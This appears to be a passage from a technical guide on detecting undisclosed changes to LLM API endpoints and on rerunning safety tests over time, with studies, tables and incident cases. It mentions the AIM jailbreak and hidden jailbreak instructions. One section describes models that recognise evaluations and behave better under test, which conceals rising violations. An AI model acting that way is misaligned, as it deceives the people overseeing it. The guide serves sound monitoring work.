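| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

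The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of requests an hour. Each side of a test used ten rounds, so collecting one side at that rate would take ten hours.

Log-probability tracking has only a small lead over the algebra benchmark, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. But it is more than 2,000 times cheaper, which matters more to anyone who wants to monitor many endpoints. It also did much better on some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas one in 16 had to be deleted before the algebra benchmark reliably detected the change, and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods struggled with LoRA, fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

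### The 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. The monitoring totaled 42.8 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A 5% threshold would have flagged nearly 19,000 of these by chance, so they needed a much stricter rule.

Every hour, the field study compared two adjacent blocks of 24 calls. It reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 comparisons. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical candidate's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the example above, with an *S* of 0.15, would not have been reported even with thousands of calls. The field study was therefore far less sensitive than the laboratory test.

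| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the exact weights. About 80% of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models, so a high proportion was likely anyway. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

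OpenAI's endpoints produced no alarms. At the study's average rate they would have produced about six, and the probability of seeing none by chance would be less than 1%. OpenAI's API was therefore probably more stable than most, at least against changes large enough to trigger the rule. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints in two months for one of these endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so most new fingerprints probably make little difference to the output.

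Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the study's 37 alarms were correct or how many changes the rule missed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Even a correct alarm may reflect an unimportant change. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same but the text attached to them changed. The likely cause was a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens and back.

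The monitor can also miss important changes. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a day's 24 calls would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a faulty server. A filter or router that reacts only to sensitive messages would leave the answer to "x" unchanged. A provider could also recognise the test and keep an old model just to answer it, though Chauvin and colleagues think that being caught would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

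### Finding prompts that are nearly tied

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

At temperature zero, rounding and batch effects determine which of two tied tokens the model returns, so repeated calls return a mix of both. Even a slight change in the weights can break the tie. If an update raises one token's score by 0.05, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 51%, which is very hard to detect, but at temperature 0.01 it rises to more than 99%.

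Finding border inputs takes time but no special access. The researchers send very short prompts three times each and keep any whose answers don't all start with the same token. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, then collect three more per input at each later check. One input would not be enough, because when two first tokens are equally likely, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time.

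In a laboratory test on nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They tested only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the success rate on the most expensive models is unknown. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, which Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes as an entirely different model.

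Border inputs may become less useful as more models reason before they answer. The test uses the first token the model generates, and on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints the API hid the reasoning that came first. The two cheapest methods also don't work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which offers neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature.

### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing uses longer answers and works at ordinary temperatures. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from an endpoint and as many from a reference. The reference can be a model's published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. They compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which the text matches:

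difference = average matches within the first set + average matches within the second set − 2 × average matches between the sets

If pairs within each set match at 12 positions on average and pairs across the sets match at 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. The difference would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. Shuffling the answers between the sets gives a p-value, as it does for log probabilities.

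In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. With many APIs, it has to compare characters instead of tokens, which makes it weaker. When comparing characters, it detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies and found that 11 did not match Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

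The test counts matching positions, so it is sensitive to trivial formatting differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found an endpoint that omitted the space at the start of each answer. The missing space made Model Equality Testing report a difference every time. After they restored the space, the test reported a difference only 21% of the time.

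Their own test avoids this problem but requires running the original weights locally. They send 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint, once each, and generate 100 local answers to every prompt. They score each answer by how highly the original model ranks its tokens, then see where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the endpoint uses the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere from first to last. If too many scores fall near one end, the endpoint is behaving differently from the original model.

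Zhu and colleagues' test can detect hidden jailbreak instructions, which is the most relevant result for an investigator facing a sudden rise in violations. They tried each of three such instructions on two models, and the test detected all six combinations more reliably than Model Equality Testing did. The test uses ordinary prompts, so a provider would find it hard to recognise. However, it missed most 8-bit versions, and it needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

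### Repeating a fixed set of prompts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the same prompts for every endpoint. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent the text, and measures how far those numbers have moved from a baseline.

An hourly test with a 5% threshold would produce more than one false alarm a day on average for an unchanged endpoint, so the monitor accumulates evidence across fingerprints instead of checking each p-value separately. The method resembles a series of bets that the endpoint has changed, with odds that are fair if it hasn't. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 100, so winnings that large are good evidence that the endpoint has changed.

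In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model, new serving software and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the next fingerprint. It took 18 hourly fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

An alarm is nearly useless on an endpoint that changes all the time, and hosts of the same model can differ in how often their endpoints change. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint for Kimi K2 set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, set off none.

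### Checking a reseller

Resellers, also called relays, pass customers' requests to other companies' models, and a dishonest one can save money by substituting a cheaper model. Comparing a reseller with its own past has limited use. *KBF* (2026), which presents another test for this purpose, points out that resellers often change their suppliers and settings. A reseller that has used a cheaper substitute from the start would also look stable.

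*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tests the reseller by comparing it with an endpoint the customer trusts. The method asks both to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. Five such prompts, with 50 answers to each from the reseller, are enough. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each prompt, and the method combines the results so that one very revealing prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones.

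The researchers tried 240 combinations of a claimed model and a substitute, drawn from 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four claimed models they studied in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time.

The answers can also be used to estimate how often a reseller substitutes another model. Suppose the claimed model chooses "blue" 70% of the time, the substitute chooses it 20% of the time, and the reseller's answers contain "blue" 55% of the time. The substitute's share is then (70 − 55) ÷ (70 − 20), or 30%. Miao and colleagues tested this kind of estimate only in simulations, where it was typically off by about six percentage points when the reseller used the substitute half the time.

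An honest reseller can fail the test because of changed settings, so a failure alone doesn't prove fraud. When the researchers added an instruction to DeepSeek's Flash model, such as to answer directly or in lowercase, the test rejected the genuine model at least 99% of the time. A dishonest reseller may pass by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the real model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the secret ones change, the reseller may have adapted to the test.

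Which method is best depends mainly on what the investigator can compare the endpoint with:

| Method | Comparison | Requests and cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The endpoint's past | One token an hour, $0.14 a year | Changes that leave the first token alone |
| Border inputs | The endpoint's past | 15 short calls per check, $2.20 a year if hourly | Changes to models with hidden reasoning or a fixed temperature |
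| Model Equality Testing | Original weights or the endpoint's past | 200–250 answers, under $1 | Many 8-bit versions |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Original weights on the investigator's machine | 100 calls and 10,000 local answers | Most 8-bit versions |
| Behavioural fingerprints | The endpoint's past or other hosts | 800 short calls per fingerprint | Small changes in settings, for many hours |
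| Multiple-choice test for resellers | A trusted endpoint | 250 calls, $0.003–$0.048, plus $0.06–$0.96 for the reference | Resellers that recognise the prompts |

### From an alarm to a cause

All these tests send their own requests, so a change in the operator's users, system prompt or classifier can't trigger an alarm. If the investigator has kept the test's settings fixed, an alarm points to a change by the provider or reseller.

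An alarm doesn't show what the provider changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *product drift*, in which a provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, from *version drift*, in which the model stays but its infrastructure, filters or default settings change. Both can produce the same alarm. Together AI's redirect was product drift. But when Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Without the changelog and Parasail's reply, an outsider could not have known which customers had received a different model.

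*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated other AI agents. The model strongly influenced the agents' preferences in eight runs in May 2026 but not in eight identical runs in June. The paper goes further than its evidence allows when it calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation". The difference is much too large to be chance, but a hidden instruction or a new default setting could also have caused it.

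*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents a subtler change in a Claude model. Anthropic says the model's name always refers to the same weights and configuration. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials, and in a later run with recovered settings it did so in 100%. One component of its bias towards "yes" or "no" halved, while another stayed exactly the same. An investigator who tracked only an overall score could have missed the change.

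An alarm also does not show that the model has become less safe. In Kaya's tests of 8-bit models, for example, changes to individual answers largely cancelled out. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the change in a model's output explained only about 39% of the variation in the change in its accuracy on programming problems.

Log probabilities don't reliably predict which answers get worse, either. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether shifts in an answer's likelihood could predict new failures on programming problems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one measure of these shifts scored 0.80 for an update of Qwen but only 0.54 for an update of Mistral.

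An alarm on the same day as a jump in violations is still a valuable lead. At the field study's average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, the chance that an unrelated change falls within a day of the jump is less than 1%. On an endpoint as unstable as DeepInfra's was in November 2025, the same timing would be no evidence that the alarm and the jump are related.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, particularly under a rule as strict as the one in the field study. If the story-writing app has saved its hourly log probabilities, the team can run a more sensitive test after the fact, because it knows which day to examine and doesn't have to guard against hundreds of thousands of chance results. It can calculate *S* for the days on either side of the jump and compare it with *S* for pairs of ordinary days. A result well outside the ordinary range would justify asking the provider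 what it changed. To find out whether the change weakened the model's refusals, the team has to send requests the model should refuse.

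## Repeating the same safety tests over time

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same 100 sensitive requests, which the models should not answer directly. The Stanford and Berkeley researchers labelled the answers by hand. They then repeated the requests inside AIM, a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story.

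| Share of requests answered | March | June | March, with jailbreak | June, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 had clearly become stricter, since a fall from 21 answers to 5 is about 3.5 standard deviations. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 is only about two standard deviations, so it may have been partly due to chance.

Chen and colleagues' paper went viral because many people took it as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Part of the evidence was a test in which GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", without really checking. Chen and colleagues'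 revised test, which included 500 composites, still showed GPT-4's accuracy falling from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, while the revised test included even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version could easily rule out.

Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that OpenAI openly offered both snapshots. The comparison therefore shows that two versions behaved differently, but not that OpenAI changed a model behind an unchanged name. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to detecting such a change by testing ChatGPT every month. ChatGPT's results changed noticeably between March and April and again between June and July, and were stable in between. Abrupt changes separated by a stable period suggest new versions, and frequent tests show roughly when each began.

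### One alias, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change in gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for the GPT-5 snapshot then used in ChatGPT. They compared conversations from mid-August 2025 with others from early October. Another model sent 20 messages in each conversation, playing a trusting user who, for example, was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. A judge model looked for four harmful behaviours in the replies, such as reinforcing delusions, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. It scored the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

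In August, harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones about tenfold, but by October protective behaviours were ahead by a similar margin. People who read the October conversations put protective behaviours ahead by only about 2.6 to 1, so the size of the reversal depends on the grader.

The August results came from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark created by one of the paper's co-authors. The October run used the same 14 opening prompts, the same simulated user (Kimi K2) and the same judge (GPT-5), but the judge looked for eight behaviours instead of nine. The two runs may also have accessed the models differently, since the October run went through OpenRouter, while Spiral-Bench describes using each provider's own API.

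Both runs also included chatgpt-4o-latest, whose results stayed roughly the same. A fault in the simulated user, the judge or OpenRouter would probably have affected GPT-4o too, so the best explanation is a change to GPT-5 itself or to the instructions OpenAI added to it. That would fit with OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, which describes an update to ChatGPT's default model that was meant to improve its responses to people in distress.

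Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants paste the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand. These are the human graders' average scores per reply in October:

| Model and route | Harmful behaviours | Protective behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, and suggested outside help about 40 times less. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, but with 14 conversations per row, that difference could be due to chance. The chat product may add a system prompt, filters and routing that the API lacks. Repeated API tests can reveal that a model has changed, but an outsider who wants to know how often ChatGPT misbehaves should test ChatGPT itself. For the same reason, an operator should send its stored prompts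 with its own system prompt and settings.

### Calibrating a safety test

A repeated test is much more useful if the team knows the smallest change it can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares finding this out to checking a laboratory scale before trusting it. A good scale gives the same reading twice for the same object, reads a known weight correctly and has a stated precision.

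Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set of 30 questions tested whether a model would decline money, access or autonomy that its task did not require. A second set of 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, making 180 prompts per set, and added 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Every version of a model answered the same prompts, so Kaplan could compare the answers in pairs. This removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others.

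The first check was a null test, in which each version answered every question twice. On the first set of questions, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. Chen and colleagues had run a simpler null test in 2023. The March version of GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of opinion questions and the June version to 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed between versions, which is much too large a difference to be noise.

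Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions. Each version used the same questions and amount of training, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. The version trained only on correct advice is an important baseline because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

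The precision of such a test depends on its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measured difference:

smallest change detected 80% of the time = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. Its square is the 7.84 in the earlier formula for comparing two prompts. On the first set of questions, Qwen with reasoning on gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time, and the smallest change Kaplan's test could detect was about 3 points. With reasoning off, and for Llama, the smallest detectable change was roughly 6.5 to 11 points. With the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

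The last step is to calculate how large an increase the test could have missed when it finds no change. Suppose the team behind the story-writing app reruns 100 stored prompts and gets 10 violations from both the old and the new snapshot. If the answers are independent, the difference of zero has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Its 90% confidence interval runs from −7 to +7 points, so the new snapshot's violation rate on such prompts could be 7 points higher. The team would be more honest to report "We found no change, and can rule out a rise of more than 7 points" than "the new snapshot is just as safe".

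### What a reasoning model can hide

Kaplan's most surprising result came from switching Qwen's reasoning on and off. This table shows how far the share of acceptable answers fell on the first set of questions, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

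With reasoning on, Kaplan could not detect the harmful training until it made up 90% of the data. At 75%, Kaplan could rule out a change of more than about 3 points, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer acceptable answers. Measurements of the model's internal activity also moved steadily as the harmful share rose, so the training had changed the model even when its answers with reasoning on looked normal.

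In a separate experiment with the 75% version, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was acceptable about as often as the answers were, so it did not appear to mask bad intentions.

This suggests that a violation rate can also jump on a day when the weights don't change. An operator might adopt a new snapshot in November, test it with reasoning on and find nothing wrong. If it switches reasoning off in December to save money, the violation rate could rise at once. Turning reasoning back on would fix the problem, but returning to the old snapshot might fix it too. To discover the problem in advance, the operator has to test both snapshots with reasoning on and off.

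Large commercial models may not behave this way. Kaplan did not test closed models or real provider updates, and trained only one version for most doses. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed Qwen's direct answers more than its reasoned ones. A provider that trains a model on reasoned answers might not see the same gap.

### Choosing prompts and sample size

The easiest way to make a safety test more sensitive is to choose requests near the limit of what the model will do. Suppose an update doubles the odds of a violation, meaning the number of violating answers for each acceptable one. The earlier formula gives the number of independent answers a team needs from each version:

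| Type of request | Old violation rate | New violation rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,600 |
| Somewhat risky | 5% | 9.5% | about 510 |
| Borderline | 30% | 46% | about 140 |

The borderline set would reveal the change with the least testing, but it can't measure how often real users receive violating answers. A set is also a poor choice if the model already answers every request in it. GPT-3.5 answered 100% of the AIM jailbreak requests in March 2023, so that test could not have detected it becoming less strict.

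Adding new questions is better than repeating old ones, as it is when testing a prompt edit. Kaplan found that the similarity between paraphrases increased the variance of a comparison by up to three times. A better judge would have helped less, because on the first set of questions the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest.

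In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed three hazards in testing language models, all of which affect repeated safety tests. The first is prompt sensitivity, meaning that a small change in wording can change the result. Testing several paraphrases helps show whether a shift is general. The second is construct validity, or whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Forty blunt requests for weapons would be a poor test of the story-writing app, whose main problem is love scenes that go too far. The third is contamination. If a provider trains a model on a public set of prompts, the model may improve on those prompts without becoming safer elsewhere.

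The length of the test conversations also affects the results. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth message and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation continued. A test that stopped after four messages would have made GPT-4o look better than it was.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends running both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one after every update. The permanent set allows comparisons over time, and the fresh set can include new jailbreaks and new kinds of request. The team should run both model versions on the same day where possible. Kaplan's readings for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between copies of the same server setup.

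Teams should save every answer as well as the total scores. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models from four families on 200 fixed questions from each of five benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. But the researchers had not kept the individual answers, so they could not compare the generations question by question.

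### When the total barely moves

An overall score can stay almost level while one category gets much worse. Here is an invented result for 1,000 stored prompts from the story-writing app:

| Category | Prompts | Violations, old snapshot | Violations, new snapshot | Prompts with a changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 200 | 20 | 50 | 34 |
| Violence | 400 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Harassment | 400 | 40 | 35 | 21 |
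| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 110 | 80 |

The overall violation rate rose from 10% to 11%, which could easily be chance. But the rate for sexual content rose from 10% to 25%, an increase of about four standard deviations. If users ask for love scenes far more often than for fights, the app's violation rate in actual use could rise sharply.

Kaplan saw the same thing in a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour. After training on harmful advice, Qwen's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its score on one kind fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions for that kind, the drop shrank to 12 points. Such shrinkage is common because chance often exaggerates the real change in a category that stands out. A team that finds a suspicious category should retest it with new prompts.

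Counting how many prompts change outcome is a simple way to notice shifts that cancel out. Abbas and colleagues define the measure as the probability that two versions give different outcomes for the same request:

outcome-change rate = prompts with a different outcome ÷ all prompts

In the example, the outcome changed for 80 of 1,000 prompts, or 8%. To interpret this figure, the team needs a null test, which compares two runs of the old snapshot. If the outcome differs between those runs for 3% of prompts, the new snapshot has changed considerably more than chance would explain. Of the 80 prompts, 45 began producing violations and 35 stopped, so the net rise was only 10. Reading those 80 answers is also much quicker than reading all 1,000.

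Chen and colleagues used an early version of this measure, which they called mismatch. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by 4.2 points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% could have gone from right to wrong, while 4.0% went from wrong to right.

The measure doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions, so a high rate is not necessarily bad. Unlike tests that detect any change in an endpoint's output, it counts only changes that cross a threshold the team has set. It therefore misses cases where a scene that already broke the policy becomes far more graphic.

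Tests should record refusals separately from acceptable answers, since a model can reduce its violations by refusing nearly everything. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often and gave more harmful answers. A team that saw this pattern in its own product would suspect that fewer refusals had caused the rise in violations. If refusals had stayed level while violations rose, it would look more closely at the content of the model's answers.

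The size of the change in that study is uncertain because its stated increases do not match the rates in its tables. The study also used 17 human raters for the first models and 12 for the successors, so some of the change could come from stricter or more lenient raters. The researchers could check this by having the same people rate stored answers from both rounds.

### Models that recognise tests

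All these methods assume that a model treats test prompts much as it treats real requests, which is becoming harder to defend. Kaplan cites research showing that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models are better at it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A team that can't rely on its tests has to monitor the model more closely in real use, but this is getting harder too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, describes the common practice of having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,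 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. Two judge models gave Kaplan's prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, but behaviour did not change less on the most test-like prompts than on the others. These changes came from ordinary fine-tuning, however, and the experiment did not include a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

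Repeated tests are especially vulnerable when a new version recognises them more often than the old one did. In this invented example, both versions behave better when they recognise a test:

| | Old snapshot | New snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate on requests it treats as real | 4% | 6% |
| Violation rate on requests it recognises as tests | 1% | 1% |
| Share of test prompts it recognises | 20% | 90% |
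| Violation rate in the test | 3.4% | 1.5% |

The test result is a weighted average, as with faulty servers. For the new snapshot it is 0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 1%, or 1.5%. The test shows violations falling by more than half while they rise by half for real users. A null test would not reveal the problem, because each snapshot would give consistent results.

If the provider shows the model's reasoning, a team can count how often each version mentions being tested. The count may include false matches, as when Kaplan's first list of words also caught the model "evaluating" its options, and it may miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing anything about it. A large rise in such mentions would still be a good reason to distrust improved test results.

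Real requests make better test prompts than invented ones, if privacy rules allow the team to use them. The team should send them with the usual system prompt and earlier messages, because a forbidden request sent alone looks like a test. It can also compare the test results with live traffic. If violations rise in live traffic but fall in the test, either the users have changed or the model is behaving differently when tested. Running today's requests through both snapshots, as described earlier, would help show which.

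## How the investigations compare, and an order for the next one

xAI noticed within hours that Grok had gone wrong in July 2025, because Grok was praising Hitler in public. Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation into Claude that August, because the faults affected a minority of requests and the complaints looked like ordinary variation.

| Case | Cause | First signal | Time to detection or repair | Check that failed | Evidence for the cause | Remedy |
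|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New weights | User complaints | 2–3 days | Offline tests, A/B test | Onset matched the rollout | Prompt edit, then rollback |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Redirected model name | Errors, slow answers | Same day to a week | Trust in a dated name | Returned version | Higher output limits; old model not restored |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | New snapshot | More content flags | Under a week | Not published | Timing; no details published | Rollback |
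| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions restored | Offensive public posts | Hours | Not published | xAI's ablations | Bot disabled, instructions deleted |
| Claude, August 2025 | Three serving faults | User complaints | About 3 weeks to open an investigation | Benchmarks, spot checks, small trial groups | Reproduced compiler bug, reports matched to changes | Fixes and rollbacks |
| Grok images, December 2025 | Viral trend and new editing feature | Sexualised public images | 8–9 days to first limits | Image safeguards | Daily counts, which could not separate the causes | Limits on users and edits |
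| Claude Code, March 2026 | Default setting, bug, prompt edit | User complaints | Repairs after 34, 15 and 4 days | Code review, staff use, evaluations | Confirmed bug, prompt ablation | All three changes reversed or fixed |
| Perspective, 2020–2023 | Updated classifier | Researchers' rescoring | Over two years for some scores | Reuse of old scores | Same text, different scores | Rescoring |

### What recurs in these cases

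In the GPT-4o case and both Claude cases, users complained before the company's own tests found a fault. The o4-mini case is the only one in which a company credited automated monitoring with the discovery. These cases probably exaggerate how often users notice first, since a company that catches a fault early has little reason to publish a postmortem.

Complaints are most useful when they are specific. Anthropic said that examples of unexpected behaviour and patterns across different uses helped it isolate the 2025 faults. After the Claude Code case, Anthropic thanked users who had posted reproducible examples. An operator can encourage specific reports with a feedback button that adds the request's time and version to each one.

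Overlapping changes also slowed both Claude investigations, and averages hid the worst-affected groups, such as people whose messages kept going to a faulty server.

A lab can shorten its search by looking inside its own system. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and the software that runs its models were unaffected, which pointed to Claude Code. A customer would have had to send the same tasks through the API and Claude Code and compare the answers.

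### An order of work

An investigator can usually start with data that already exists and leave experiments on the live system until last.

| Step | Work | Typical effort | What it can rule out | What an API customer may lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the count | Recount flags, conversations and accounts from raw logs | Minutes | Logging faults, chance, a single script | Nothing |
| 2. Rescore stored answers | Score both days with both classifier versions and read a sample | Hours | A changed classifier | A retired version of a hosted classifier |
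| 3. Rerun stored prompts | Compare today's system with earlier results | Hours | Users as the only cause, if violations rise | A retired snapshot |
| 4. Split the rate | Group conversations by segment, version, prompt, server and hour | Minutes with good logs | Causes that do not fit the affected group | Server pools, hidden instructions |
| 5. Line up the onset | List every deployment near the start | Hours | Changes made after the rise began | The provider's deployment records |
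| 6. Ablate or roll back | Restore one part at a time | Hours to days | Parts whose restoration makes no difference | Control of weights and servers |

Checking the count comes first because the other investigations are pointless if it is wrong. If a logging fault lost about a third of the story-writing app's unflagged conversations, the usual 380 flags would produce a rate of 0.29% with no additional violations.

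Rescoring comes before splitting the rate because a faulty classifier would distort every group's rate. Splitting takes only minutes if the team has kept a record of every request, so the team can do it while the stored prompts are running.

Where steps don't depend on each other, the team can rank them by a simple ratio:

priority = chance that the step finds the cause ÷ hours it takes

Suppose rescoring takes one hour and finds the cause 25% of the time, while ablation takes 20 hours and finds it 30% of the time. Rescoring first takes 1 + 0.75 × 20, or 16 hours on average. Ablating first takes 20 + 0.70 × 1, or 20.7 hours. The probabilities will be guesses at first, but a team can improve them by recording the cause of every alert. A team that edits its prompt daily and never changes its classifier might reasonably test the prompt sooner.

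For the fifth step, the CUSUM chart gives a rough starting time, the last moment its sum was zero before the alarm. The list of deployments should include changes to settings, filters and logging as well as models. A language model can help review this list. When Anthropic gave its review tool the faulty Claude Code changes and the relevant code repositories, the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the changes were faulty, and it did not report how often the tool flags harmless changes.

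### What each cause predicts

The table assumes that the team scores all stored prompts with one classifier version and sends them through the whole current system, including the system prompt and output filter.

| Cause | Stored answers | Stored prompts | Split of live traffic | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging fault | No rise after a correct recount | No rise | Missing or duplicate records | Logging change |
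| Changed classifier | New version flags more on both days | No rise | Rise follows the classifier version | Classifier deployment |
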